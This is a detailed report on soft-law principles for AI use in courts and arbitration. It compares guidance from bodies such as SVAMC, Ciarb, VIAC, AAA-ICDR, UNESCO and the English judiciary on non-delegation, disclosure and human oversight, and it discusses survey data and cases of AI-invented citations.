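# Soft-law principles for AI in adjudication: non-delegation, transparency and human oversight

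## Background: judges, arbitrators and the AI tools they use

Adjudication means deciding a legal dispute with binding effect. Judges do this in court, and arbitrators do it in private because the parties have agreed to accept their decision. Both now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case files, summarise arguments and sometimes draft text, and courts, arbitral institutions and professional bodies have been writing guidance on the limits of that use. UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, could cite only a few official texts for courts in the draft guidelines it released for consultation, including guidance from Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but many more have followed.

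Most of these texts are soft law, meaning written guidance that is not binding by itself but can gain force through the parties' agreement, a judge's or tribunal's order, professional discipline or a court decision. Their wording and strength vary considerably, but three principles recur. Non-delegation means that the appointed decision-maker may not hand the decision to anyone or anything else. Transparency mainly means telling the parties or the public that a judge or arbitrator used AI, which tool they used and for what purpose. Explaining how a model reached its output is a separate matter. Human oversight means that a person with the power to reject AI output checks and corrects it, and takes responsibility for it.

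### Public office and private agreement

A judge holds a public office. The state grants the power to decide, the law limits it, and people are subject to it whether or not they agreed to be. *Beyond the Courtroom* (Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, September 2026) describes a court as a single, sovereign and publicly accountable institution, in which the judge, the registry and the system count as one actor. A rule for courts can therefore treat "the Court" as the user of AI. In arbitration, the parties' lawyers, the tribunal and the institution that administers the case are separate users with separate duties.

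An arbitrator's authority comes from a contract. Typically, two companies agree in a commercial contract to send any dispute to arbitration, often years before one arises. When one does, they appoint a single arbitrator or a panel, called the tribunal, to decide it. Lawyers call this task the tribunal's mandate. The tribunal has little power beyond that agreement. Respondents to the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), which the law firm White & Case ran with Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that arbitrators cannot compel third parties to take part or provide evidence.

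In return, the parties get more choice. For disputes that raise public interest issues, 47% of the respondents said that one of arbitration's main advantages was the ability to select arbitrators with relevant experience or knowledge, and 42% said the same of the chance to avoid particular legal systems or national courts. A party that picked an arbitrator for her expertise has an obvious reason to object if another person or an AI tool decides the case instead.

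The tribunal's binding decision is an award. Courts enforce awards much as they enforce judgments, and the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, extends this across borders. The losing party can ask a court at the arbitration's legal home, its seat, to annul the award (called "setting aside", or "vacatur" in US law). In most countries the court checks whether the parties had a valid agreement, whether each could present its case, whether the tribunal stayed within the questions put to it and followed the agreed procedure, and whether the result violates basic public policy. The court does not rehear the case, and a legal error alone usually does not invalidate the award.

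Courts review awards only on narrow grounds because the parties agreed to a final decision outside the courts, and a full appeal would return the dispute to court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Artificial Intelligence In The Hearing Room* (2026) describes a Québec case in which a court annulled an award whose citations were all invented by AI, though the error of law alone would not have been enough. A judge's mistake can usually be appealed, so an AI error that an arbitrator misses is harder to undo than one that a judge misses. It may also be harder to find because arbitration is confidential, and Singh and Sharma worry that confidentiality may hide such errors completely.

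### What generative AI does with a case file

AI has no settled definition, as Mondaq's *Practical Realities Of AI In International IP Arbitration* points out. The judiciary of England and Wales defines it as computer systems able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Read literally, that definition covers the document-review software that litigators have used since about 2012 without much controversy. The recent guidance mostly responds to the narrower category of generative AI, and in particular to large language models. These systems learn from a very large body of writing which words are likely to follow which, and use this to generate new text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Legal publishers such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell versions tied to their own research databases.

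Such a tool can do roughly five things with a case file. It can search thousands of pages for the passages that bear on a point. It can also summarise the file. Before a hearing, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, gives the court filings to an AI tool and gets back a timeline of the case and a list of each side's claims. He says this work would take his law clerks between half an hour and an hour, according to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. The tool can translate, and India's Supreme Court already uses AI software to translate documents between English and ten Indian languages. It can draft anything from a routine letter to a full judgment, and Rodriguez sometimes has it draft a ruling once he has made up his mind. Finally, it can answer legal questions. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used a tool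 during a hearing to research a point that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

An arbitrator can ask an AI model to find the authorities on limitation clauses, and can just as easily ask the same model which party has the stronger argument. Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?* treats the first request as close to ordinary legal research and the second as asking the model to adjudicate.

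A hallucination is invented content, such as a non-existent case, that an AI tool presents as real. Language models hallucinate because they produce text that plausibly fits the request. A plausible legal citation is easy to produce because it needs only two party names, a year, a court and a page number, and readers can't tell an invented one from a genuine one without looking it up. Research products reduce the risk by first searching a database of real decisions, then having the model write from the results, with links to the sources. The model can still misdescribe a real case. Error rates vary with the tool and the question, and they change with each generation of models, so measurements from two or three years ago are a poor guide to current products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes a particular difficulty for arbitration, which is that many of its authoritative sources are behind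 paywalls in separate collections that a general tool may not reach.

### How many adjudicators use AI

UNESCO ran the first widely cited survey between September 2023 and April 2024. It covered "judicial operators", a group that includes prosecutors, lawyers and court staff as well as judges. Of those who answered, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% reported that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. The figures are old and do not separate judges from other respondents, but the gap between use and guidance was a large part of the justification for UNESCO's own guidelines.

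*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on US federal judges. It reports the results of a short questionnaire sent in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges then serving. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any.

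Legal research was the most common use of AI among the federal judges surveyed, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% to edit them. The list of tools included the AI features built into Westlaw and Lexis, the standard research platforms, so some of the 60% who reported using AI may have done little more than try a new feature in software they already used.

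Only 112 judges responded, six of them from the courts of appeals, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to answer. Rodriguez, the Texas judge with the timelines, co-wrote the study with four others. Still, a random sample with a 22% response rate is better than most of the evidence on this subject.

*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that 84% of 1,041 Brazilian judges surveyed by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, used AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024. Use has probably risen, but the 2024 baseline is uncertain. Justen, Pereira, Oliveira & Talamini (2026) cite a 2024 report by the same council in which about half of judges and court staff had some experience with generative AI. The two 2024 figures may differ because one measures use at work and the other includes people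 who had only tried a chatbot.

Among the Brazilian judges who use AI, 62.1% said they never disclose it, 5.5% said they always do, and 97.1% said they always review the output. The review figure is probably less reliable than the non-disclosure figure, because judges have a strong reason to claim they checked the output and little reason to say falsely that they don't disclose using AI.

Arbitration surveys have mostly measured opinion. White & Case and Queen Mary asked whether it is appropriate for arbitrators to use AI for particular tasks, and told respondents to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the result. Approval fell as the tasks came closer to the decision:

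| Task for the arbitrator's AI tool | Respondents who found it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% |

Supporters of using AI for calculations saw the task as arithmetic. All the damages experts the researchers interviewed disagreed, because nobody can inspect the method or the assumptions behind the number. A subtler objection, raised against AI summaries, was that working through the facts is part of how an arbitrator reaches a decision. At least 80% of both arbitrators and counsel opposed using AI for legal reasoning.

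Despite these reservations, respondents expected to use AI more. Over the previous five years, 64% had used it at least sometimes for factual or legal research, and 91% expected to do so in the next five. The figures for evaluating legal arguments were 29% and 69%. But the respondents include counsel and in-house lawyers as well as arbitrators, so these figures do not show how many tribunals use AI on live cases.

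Evidence on that point is thin. *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* (2026), a January article in the Daily Journal about a survey of arbitrators, called them notably cautious about generative AI, if not resistant. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, as the title claims, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it. The association also offers an AI-drafted arbitration service, so it has a stake in the answer. In July 2026, a task force of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose arbitration rules are among the most widely used, launched its own survey to find out what practitioners, arbitrators and institutions do in practice, according to CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026).

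### Backlogs, cheap tools and errors

Judges who adopt AI tend to cite the volume of cases as their reason. Brazil's courts received a record 40.9 million new cases in 2025 and ended the year with 75.5 million pending, according to National Council of Justice figures in Estado de Minas' *Brasil registra 40,9 milhões de novos processos* (2026). Roberto Corcioli, a São Paulo judge, told Galf (2026) in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* that he took a civil court post in 2025 only because he was ready to use AI on a caseload he called absurd. He says his team checks everything. Claimed gains can be very large. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina raised case processing by nearly 300%, but does not explain how the increase was measured.

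The tools are also easy to get. A judge can open a free chatbot without asking a court administrator for a budget or permission, and in 2024 most Brazilian users relied on free or open tools. Vendors now sell directly to courts as well. Los Angeles County's trial court began testing a product from the start-up Learned Hand in March 2026, and the company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and Michigan's Supreme Court also use it. Rules and training have come more slowly. Among the federal judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey, 45.5% said their court administration had provided no AI training. About a third allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and roughly a quarter had no official policy.

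Meanwhile, the errors spread from lawyers' filings into decisions. Besides the Québec award, there were decisions by two Indian company-law tribunals, which India's Supreme Court condemned in July 2026 for relying on AI-invented material as if it were precedent. In the earlier White & Case survey, 51% of arbitration users named undetected errors and bias among the main obstacles to wider use of AI, 38% named the lack of regulation or guidelines, and 28% feared that losing parties would challenge awards because the arbitrator had used AI. The ICC did not address AI in its 2026 arbitration rules. At the end of November 2026, a member of its task force told a conference in Miami that there would soon be a framework that lets arbitrators use AI for efficiency but keeps the decision with them, according to Bolado (2026), *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*.

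## The texts, who wrote them and how they gain force

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a Californian non-profit that promotes arbitration for technology disputes, was the first body to release AI guidelines for arbitration to the public. SVAMC (2023) opened a draft for comment in August 2023, written by a group of eight led by Benjamin Malek. The draft, SVAMC's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023), carried a warning not to rely on it before the final version appeared. Comments were due within a month, but the consultation lasted six months, and SVAMC published the final Guidelines on 30 April 2024.

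Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version* compares the two versions. The draft offered two alternative duties to disclose the use of AI. At panel discussions in Paris in March 2024, some of the audience objected, particularly lawyers from larger firms that already used AI daily, and SVAMC replaced the general duty with a case-by-case decision. SVAMC also tightened the rule for arbitrators by moving their duty to analyse the facts, law and evidence independently from the commentary into the guideline itself. The blog reports no comparable objections to that change.

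Next came the Stockholm-based SCC Arbitration Institute, whose board adopted its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* in October 2024. The guide is very short and imposes no specific obligations, and the parties' agreement and mandatory law take precedence over it. The institute's *SCC policies & guides* page adds that nobody should treat such documents as extra arbitration rules. The guide does rely on a binding text, the European Union's AI Act. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a tribunal uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts, and the guide's advice is mainly for tribunals that use AI in that way.

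According to the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC), its think tank on legal technology met throughout 2024, and the centre released the resulting note, VIAC (2025), for its fiftieth anniversary. The note is non-binding, and VIAC's arbitration rules prevail over it. VIAC declined to define AI because it expected any definition to go out of date. Arbitrators and parties who want to apply the note to their case must therefore agree to do so and agree which tools it covers. Most of the note's provisions still use "shall", the usual word for a binding duty, so the verbs in these documents are a poor guide to their legal strength.

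The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) issued their first set of principles in November 2023, while SVAMC was still collecting comments. SVAMC's claim to the first finished guidelines, which Lewis Silkin (2026) repeats, therefore depends on whether those principles count as guidelines. AAA-ICDR issued guidance for arbitrators in March 2025. In May 2025 an in-house working group replaced the 2023 principles with new standards, as AAA-ICDR's *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR* explains. AAA-ICDR's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* gives separate duties to advocates, to "neutrals" (arbitrators and mediators) and to the organisations that administer cases. Including those organisations makes sense for an association that builds its own AI products. The Stockholm and Vienna texts place no duties on the institution, and VIAC expressly disclaims liability for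 what arbitrators and parties do with AI.

The most detailed arbitration text is the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London. A committee of twelve, chaired by Claire Morel de Westgaver, drafted the guideline. Ciarb first published it in March 2025 and updated it that September. It covers AI use by parties and by arbitrators in separate parts, and includes a template agreement and a template procedural order.

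Several of the busiest institutions have no dedicated AI guidance. In February 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) found none at the ICC or at the main centres in London, Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) is revising its 2020 rules, with AI as one of the themes. A draft for comment was expected in late 2026, according to the first part of Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026).

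### Texts for judges

Courts took up the subject at about the same time. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance to judges in December 2023 and last updated it in October 2025. In October 2026 it added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which covers current uses, governance and safeguards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) identifies five core principles in it. The statement came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who was about to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that Birss described the policy in those words. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that he used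 ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful".

Neither document is law, and a party could not overturn a judgment merely by showing that the judge ignored one of them. But the statement does have practical force, because it requires all oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools to go through a central steering group. The judiciary can therefore control which tools its judges officially receive, though it has much less control over what they open in a browser.

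UNESCO published the final version of its court guidelines, which contain 15 principles, in December 2025. UNESCO has no authority over any court, so national judiciaries can adopt, adapt or ignore the principles. By contrast, the constitution of the Philippines gives its Supreme Court administrative supervision over all other courts, so that court's governance framework for what it calls human-centred augmented intelligence is closer to an instruction than to advice.

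The Indian Supreme Court's draft Regulations of 3 June 2026 contain 57 regulations in ten chapters. Singh and Sharma, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, call them the most granular attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI in adjudication. The Regulations were still a draft when Singh and Sharma wrote in mid-September 2026, and they bind nobody until the court adopts them.

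In California, a binding 2025 rule of court requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but the rule covers judges only for work outside their adjudicative role. For adjudication, the state's Judicial Council adopted an advisory standard. The likely reason is judicial independence, since administrators may tell staff how to work but have to be more careful about telling judges how to decide. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, also chose guidelines for its judges in late 2024, but made them much stricter than England's. Under them, a judge should not use generative AI to formulate reasons or assess evidence.

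### Lawyers' codes and the lawyer who sits as arbitrator

Many arbitrators are practising lawyers, so they already have professional duties that bear on AI. In the United States the main text is Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA), from July 2024. The ABA publishes model rules, which the states adopt in their own versions, and opinions on how to read them, but it does not license lawyers. Opinion 512 applies existing duties to generative AI, including those of competence, confidentiality, supervision, candour towards the court and reasonable fees, and creates no new ones. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe took a similar approach in its guide of October 2025. The newest English text is the Law Society's 58-page practice note for solicitors, which followed the judiciary's position statement in the autumn of 2026, according to *New Judicial Review Guidance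 Explained* (Lancefield, 2026).

When a lawyer sits as arbitrator, the duty of competence is almost unchanged. Like counsel, an arbitrator has to understand a tool well enough to know where it fails. Under the AAA-ICDR standards, neutrals should keep a working knowledge of what AI can do. The duty of confidentiality also carries over, but consent is more complicated because an arbitrator holds documents from both sides. A client can consent to her lawyer putting her documents into an AI tool, but her consent does not cover the other side's documents.

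The duty of supervision is a much worse fit. A partner in a law firm can have an associate or an AI tool draft an entire brief, then review it carefully and sign it. That does her job, since the client is paying for a good brief. Supervision can make it safe to delegate a task, but an arbitrator still may not delegate her decision, because the parties chose her to reach it. She would breach her mandate by signing a decision somebody else had reached, even if she reviewed it carefully and it was correct.

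Counsel's duty of candour forbids them to put a false authority before the tribunal, and the ABA's model rules count an arbitrator in a binding arbitration as a tribunal. The arbitrator has nobody above her in the case to owe that duty to, so her nearest equivalent is the duty to let both parties comment on anything she plans to rely on. SVAMC's Guideline 7 applies this duty to AI by requiring an arbitrator who wants to use AI output from outside the case record to tell the parties about it first and hear their comments.

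Lawyers also owe their clients independent professional judgement, meaning advice that serves the client and is free of outside interests. An arbitrator, by contrast, has to be independent of both sides, so AAA-ICDR warns neutrals not to rely too heavily on AI output from one party or one vendor.

Professional discipline applies only to people who hold a professional licence. A bar association, for example, has no authority over an engineer who sits as arbitrator in a construction dispute. Under the VIAC note, arbitrators must consider the ethical rules that apply to them, but this adds little for someone whose profession has no rule on AI.

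Some codes address the decision-maker directly. According to Mondaq, Advisory Opinion 28 of the National Academy of Arbitrators, whose members decide disputes between employers and unions, treats AI as a "virtual assistant" and distinguishes using it as an aid from delegating the decision to it. West Virginia's Judicial Investigation Commission advised in October 2023 that a judge may use AI for research but never to decide the outcome of a case. The opinion is advisory, but the state's judges have good reason to follow it because the commission also investigates complaints against them.

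The table compares the main texts, ordered by date. "Delegation" here means what the adjudicator, or the lawyer in the ABA's case, must keep.

| Text | Addressed to | Legal status | Delegation | Disclosure | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, guidance December 2023, statement October 2026 | Judges in England and Wales | Guidance and policy | The outcome and the reasoning | No general duty in individual cases | Judge reviews and approves every output |
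| SVAMC, April 2024 | Everyone in an arbitration | Applies by agreement, order or an institution's adoption | The whole personal mandate | Case by case | User answers for the output |
| ABA Opinion 512, July 2024 | US lawyers | Advisory reading of model rules | Professional judgement | To the client, in some cases | Depends on tool and task |
| SCC Arbitration Institute, October 2024 | Mainly tribunals in its cases | Guidance without obligations | The decision and the reasoning | Encouraged for work on facts and law | Appropriate review before use |
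| AAA-ICDR, March and May 2025 | Arbitrators; also advocates and administrators | Guidance | Control of the decision | Where AI materially affects process or reasoning | Against primary sources |
| Ciarb, March 2025, updated September | Parties and arbitrators | Guidance, with templates that can bind | Decision-making powers | Consult the parties first | Independent verification |
| VIAC, April 2025 | Arbitrators, secretaries and counsel in its cases | Non-binding | Any decision that may affect the case | Arbitrator's discretion | User answers for the output |
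| UNESCO, December 2025 | Courts and their staff | Non-binding | The judge's decision | Among the 15 principles | Among the 15 principles |
| India's Supreme Court, June 2026 | Courts | Draft | Human judgement, with AI "strictly subservient" | Required for AI-generated evidence | Accountability rests only on humans |

### How guidance comes to bind

Two companies can make any of the arbitration texts part of their agreement. Ciarb has a template designed for this, which can stand alone or form part of the arbitration clause. In it, the companies list the AI tools and uses they allow, set conditions for the tribunal's use of AI, and adopt the Ciarb Guideline as guiding principles for everyone in the case.

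Agreement matters because a court may refuse to enforce an award under Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention if the procedure did not follow what the parties agreed, as Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* notes. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes, has a matching ground for setting an award aside. Once the Guideline is in the contract, a losing party can argue that an arbitrator who ignored it departed from the agreed procedure.

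The argument will not always succeed. "Guiding principles" is weak language, and an arbitrator could say that she took guidance from the text without following every part of it. The template also provides that the Guideline prevails if the two conflict, so the general text could override an arrangement the parties negotiated for their own tribunal unless they strike out that line. The text can also change between the contract and the dispute. Ciarb updated its Guideline within six months, and both versions carry the same name and year.

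Most contracts don't mention AI, so the first realistic opportunity to adopt one of these texts usually comes after a dispute has begun. The tribunal holds a case management conference with the parties and then issues its first procedural order, which sets the timetable and the ground rules. In SVAMC's model clause for this order, the tribunal and the parties agree that the SVAMC Guidelines apply as guiding principles to all participants. Because the parties have accepted the clause, it is arguably part of the agreed procedure that a court can later enforce. Under Ciarb's short template, the tribunal instead consults the parties and then orders everyone, itself included, to be guided by the Ciarb text.

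Ciarb's long template leaves the parties and the tribunal much to settle even after everyone accepts a guideline. It creates a category of high-risk AI use, which includes any use that could exert a non-human influence on the award, and sets deadlines for notice, comments and a decision before the tribunal may begin such a use. But it leaves blank the lists of which uses are high-risk and which are not, so the parties and the tribunal must answer the question on which they most need help.

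An order is easier to enforce against the parties than against the tribunal. If counsel breaks it, Ciarb's text lets the arbitrators draw adverse inferences or take the breach into account when they award costs. Nobody inside the arbitration can penalise an arbitrator who breaks it, though a party can ask for her removal or wait and challenge the award. In the meantime, the tribunal can amend its own order.

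Parties who choose an institution's arbitration normally accept its rules as part of their contract, so one sentence about AI in the rules would bind the parties in thousands of cases without their having to negotiate it. AAA-ICDR has used this route for its AI-drafted arbitration service. The second part of Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the service has its own rulebook, in effect since 18 February 2026, and applies only if both parties opt in.

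Arbitration Forums, a US organisation that handles disputes between insurers, also uses its terms of use to restrict AI. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLM) in Arbitration* bars arbitrators from using AI to generate or influence decisions. The terms of use forbid anyone to put the organisation's data into an AI system without written permission, so an arbitrator who pastes a case file into a chatbot without that permission breaks them even if she ignores the answer. This regime is stricter than any of the well-known guidelines, and it seems easier to apply because a breach doesn't depend on how much the output influenced her.

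Courts can turn guidance into procedure through a practice direction, which supplements the rules of court. On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended a practice direction on AI. The direction would codify existing case law on using AI in civil proceedings and on sanctions for misuse, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). The council wants professional regulators to keep the main responsibility for lawyers, partly because they can update their guidance more easily. It also wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements.

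Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that judges' own use of AI was outside the council's terms of reference. The Administrative Court's 2026 guide also focuses on court users. According to Lancefield, it warns people who bring judicial review claims that careless use of AI can lead to costs orders, loss of the claim, referral to a regulator or contempt proceedings. In England, then, the rules that carry penalties apply to people who appear before judges, while judges have guidance on their own use of AI.

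A court can also give a guideline weight by citing it, as courts have done in arbitration. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest are not binding by themselves, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has long treated them as a useful working tool when a party challenges an arbitrator, and courts elsewhere discuss them too. Courts could likewise use an AI guideline as evidence of what a careful arbitrator does. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case about invented citations in lawyers' filings, the English High Court reviewed the professional guidance on AI and concluded that guidance alone was not enough, because lawyers were not following it.

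But judges can reach the same result without a guideline. The Québec court that annulled the award with invented citations treated the problem as a serious procedural failing, because AI had drafted all of the reasoning. In its July 2026 judgment on the two company-law tribunals, India's Supreme Court said judges may use AI only to aid adjudication and must keep control of it. Every court in India must follow the law the Supreme Court declares, so part of what the draft Regulations contain may already bind Indian judges.

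### The ICC's silence

ICC (2026) announced that its revised Rules would take effect on 1 June 2026, and they contain no provision on AI. The reason can't be a lack of interest in technology, because the same Rules make electronic communication the default and allow electronic signatures on awards, as the first part of Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* points out. The ICC also moved a fixed list of case management techniques from the Rules into guidance from its Secretariat, which it can revise much faster than the Rules. It may address AI in guidance too.

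Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* goes further and argues that the Rules already govern AI. Where the Rules are silent on procedure, Article 20 lets the parties settle it, or the tribunal if they do not. On all other matters the Rules leave out, Article 46 requires the tribunal and the ICC's Court, an administrative body and not a court of law, to make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable. An arbitrator who relies on unchecked AI output puts the award at risk and so, on this reading, breaches Article 46. Under Article 37(3), the ICC's Court examines draft awards with validity and enforceability in mind. Article 44 lets a tribunal appoint a secretary but not delegate its decision to one, and the essay applies the same limit to AI.

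The essay is convincing that an ICC tribunal has the power to regulate AI in its own case, but less convincing about arbitrators' duties. It anticipates the objection that Article 46 is boilerplate, and answers that the article is the operative rule for whatever the Rules don't mention. That may be so, and a duty to make every effort does give an arbitrator a reason to check citations. But it doesn't settle whether she must tell the parties which tool she used. Most modern rulebooks have a general clause of this kind, so the same reasoning would make nearly all of them AI rules. Article 37(3) is more distinctive, since few other institutions examine draft awards as closely as the ICC does. A reader at the ICC might well catch an invented case before the award goes out. But the examination goes only as far as is practicable, and nothing in the essay's account requires anyone to look up the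 citations.

Article 23(2) allows a tribunal to adopt techniques from the Secretariat's guidance, which takes account of work by the ICC's Commission on Arbitration and ADR. The commission has more than 1,400 members from over 100 countries and hosts the AI task force, which Greg Falkof, Emily Hay and Megan Ma co-chair, according to ICC's *Commission on Arbitration and ADR*. Tribunals could therefore use the task force's promised framework in ICC cases without any change to the Rules, but Article 23(2) would not oblige them to.

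### Shared wording and separate origins

Law firms that survey these texts usually report a consensus. Lewis Silkin finds one on human responsibility and non-delegation, and Mondaq calls non-delegation the point on which five arbitration texts most clearly agree. But the drafters largely did not reach this view independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent views would be.

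Some of the wording is too similar to be coincidental. SVAMC's final text provides that AI shall not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. VIAC's note, a year later, has nearly the same sentence, with "substitute" for "replace". Ciarb's template agreement refers to a personal obligation to analyse the same three things independently, and its clause on guiding principles closely follows SVAMC's model clause. The EU's AI Act is another common source. The Stockholm guide quotes its description of high-risk judicial work, and Ciarb's list of tasks that a tribunal should avoid delegating follows that description almost phrase by phrase.

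The texts have different named drafters. None of SVAMC's eight original drafters appears on Ciarb's committee or in VIAC's working group of seven. But the drafters belong to a small profession whose members attend the same conferences. One VIAC drafter, Mihaela Apostol, also sits on the International Bar Association's AI task force, and another, Seán McCarthy, used to work at the ICC's Secretariat.

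The institutions also coordinate in public. In July 2026 Ciarb and 15 others wrote to the European Commission about its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. According to Ciarb's *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI* (2026), they asked the Commission to confirm that the AI Act's duties cover the AI that tribunals use to decide cases, and to reconsider how it classifies bodies that handle investment disputes. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026) lists the ICC among the signatories. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog essay notes that the EU has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives the institutions time to press their case.

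Other texts developed more independently. West Virginia's commission and the English judiciary both wrote theirs in late 2023, months before SVAMC finished its Guidelines, and they started from the duties of a public judge. The National Academy of Arbitrators started from labour arbitration, which has its own code and customs. Courts in Victoria, Singapore and the United Kingdom all ask users to confirm that AI-assisted documents are reliable, according to Freshfields' *Principles guiding the use of AI in arbitral proceedings*. These bodies have very different traditions but all keep the decision with a human, which is better evidence of real agreement than overlapping sentences in several arbitration texts.

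The texts agree on non-delegation but not on disclosure, even within the small group written for arbitration. SVAMC's text imposes no general duty on an arbitrator to disclose that she wants to use AI to help analyse the evidence. The Stockholm text encourages her to disclose it, and the Vienna text leaves the choice to her. Under Ciarb's text, she should ask the parties and drop the tool if they disagree. The drafters had more freedom on disclosure than on delegation, where they had very little. The New York Convention and national arbitration laws already protected the parties' choice of who decides, so a guideline that let arbitrators hand over the decision would have put their awards at risk.

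## Non-delegation: where the rule comes from and how strong it is

Judges and arbitrators must both decide cases themselves, but for different reasons. The parties choose an arbitrator for who she is, so only they can release her from the duty. A judge's duty comes from holding an office under a law that the litigants cannot change.

### The arbitrator's personal mandate

Lawyers call an arbitrator's appointment *intuitu personae*, meaning that it depends on the identity of the person appointed. It is therefore subject to the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, under which someone who exercises a power on behalf of others may not delegate it without their permission. In the English case *P v Q & Ors*, Popplewell (2017) quotes Gary Born's arbitration treatise on the duties that an arbitrator must perform personally: deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations, and evaluating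 the parties' submissions and evidence.

A correct result does not excuse a breach of the non-delegation rule. Rodríguez (2026), in *Where is the Line?*, applies this to an arbitrator who lets AI decide a case and issues an error-free award. He thinks the breach could be enough for a court to annul the award, depending on the country, and that telling the parties about the use of AI would not cure it.

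The parties can loosen the rule in advance. For example, parties who choose the LCIA's rules accept that the other two arbitrators may authorise the chair to make procedural rulings alone. The AAA-ICDR's AI-drafted awards raise the harder question of whether parties can also agree to let a machine decide the whole case.

### The claimed right to a human judge

Litigants have no comparable freedom in court, because the law gives the judge's office to a named person, and neither the judge nor the litigants can transfer it.

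In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further and treats access to a human judge as a human right. She bases this on her reading of Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The committee that monitors the Covenant regards the right to such a tribunal as absolute. If she is right, no backlog could justify denying someone a human judge.

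The Covenant does not mention human judges, so this is an interpretation, and a rapporteur's report binds no state. But the interpretation fits the existing standards well. They require a judge to resist pressure from any source, keep her own prejudices out of the decision and appear impartial to a reasonable observer, and these duties all seem to presuppose a person. Satterthwaite also warns that private companies could influence judgments through the way they design and train the tools, and that litigants would struggle to contest a decision that nobody can explain. She repeats UNESCO's concern that judges may start writing reasons to justify departing from the system's answer, when they should be explaining their own.

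Most of these dangers come from defects that better tools or procurement might reduce. Anyone who thinks the right would still apply if the machine were fair, explainable and publicly owned needs a further argument, perhaps that people subject to the state's power deserve a decision from someone who can answer for it. The right would also do little to limit a human judge's use of AI, since a litigant whose judge relies heavily on a chatbot still has a human judge.

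### Laws that require a natural person

Some countries' rules on who can be an arbitrator exclude software. In France, only natural persons may act as arbitrators, as Mondaq notes. This rule, in Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure, was a response to companies rather than computers. If a contract names a company as arbitrator, the company may only organise the arbitration. The rule appears in the code's chapter on domestic arbitration, and the code does not extend it to international cases.

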